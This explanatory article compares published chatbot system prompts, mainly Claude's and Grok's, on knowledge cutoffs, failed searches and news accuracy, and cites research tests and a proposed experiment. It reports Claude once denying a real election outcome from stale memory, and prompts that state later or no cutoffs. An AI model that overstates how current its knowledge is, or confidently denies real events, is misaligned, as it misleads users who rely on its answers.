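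Anthropic has sometimes had to address specific events in Claude's prompt. According to Willison, Claude's knowledge that Donald Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election led it to deny that he was president after he later won. Anthropic added a correction to the prompt, then removed it for Claude Opus 4.7, which had a knowledge cutoff of January 2026.

### Rules for an empty search

The published Opus 5 prompt has only one rule about what to do when a search fails, and it covers medicine for children. If a user asks about a dose, Claude should look for the product's official label. If it can't find the label, it must not give a number from memory and should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or a doctor. If it finds the label but no dose is listed for the child's age or weight, it should say so.

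In its prompt, Anthropic distinguishes a failed search from a reliable source that doesn't contain the answer. The distinction also matters for dated events, but the prompt has no similar rule for news.

Anthropic may have such a rule elsewhere. Willison points out that the company doesn't publish every part of its prompts. When he asked Claude what was missing, its list included guidelines for web search and citation. A model's description of its own instructions isn't fully reliable, but the published text is incomplete, so nobody can infer all of Claude's search rules from it.

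*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which reports the BBC news test, compares the Claude prompt available in April 2026 with a November 2025 version of the prompt that xAI publishes for Grok. The researchers found no official prompts for GPT-5 or Gemini.

xAI told Grok that its knowledge was "continuously updated" and had no strict cutoff, although the researchers list November 2024 as the cutoff for the Grok 4 model they tested. A model that believes this has less reason to distrust an old memory. xAI also encouraged Grok to search widely on the social network X, including for fast-moving events. That could compensate if Grok does search, but not if it answers from memory.

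Claude's prompt was more cautious, but it too gave a later cutoff than the documented one, August 2025 instead of January 2025. The researchers consider this a product convention. If the documented date is right, the prompt could make Claude overconfident about the seven months between the two dates.

### Written rules and actual behaviour

A published prompt is evidence of what a developer wants, but only tests can show how often the model complies. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy on altered questions in the BBC test, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out false details more often. Suzgun and colleagues explicitly do not attribute these results to the models' prompts. The models also differ in their training, search engines and ways of ranking sources. The researchers collected the replies through developer interfaces, whereas Anthropic writes its published prompts for Claude's website and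 apps, so the Claude model they tested may not have received these instructions.

Other evidence about Claude is just as indirect. When WIRED asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Claude didn't deny it, which is consistent with Anthropic's rule, but that was only one question. In Chandradevan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5.5 almost always answered after a failed search, but the questions were about old facts, so the rule about events after the model's cutoff didn't apply.

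A direct test of how much the written rule changes the model's behaviour would compare its answers with and without the published prompt. Researchers would ask about real and invented events from after the model's training cutoff, running each question under four conditions: search working, switched off, returning an empty list and returning an error. Graders would count how often the model confirmed an invented event, denied a real one or abstained when a working search would have found the answer.
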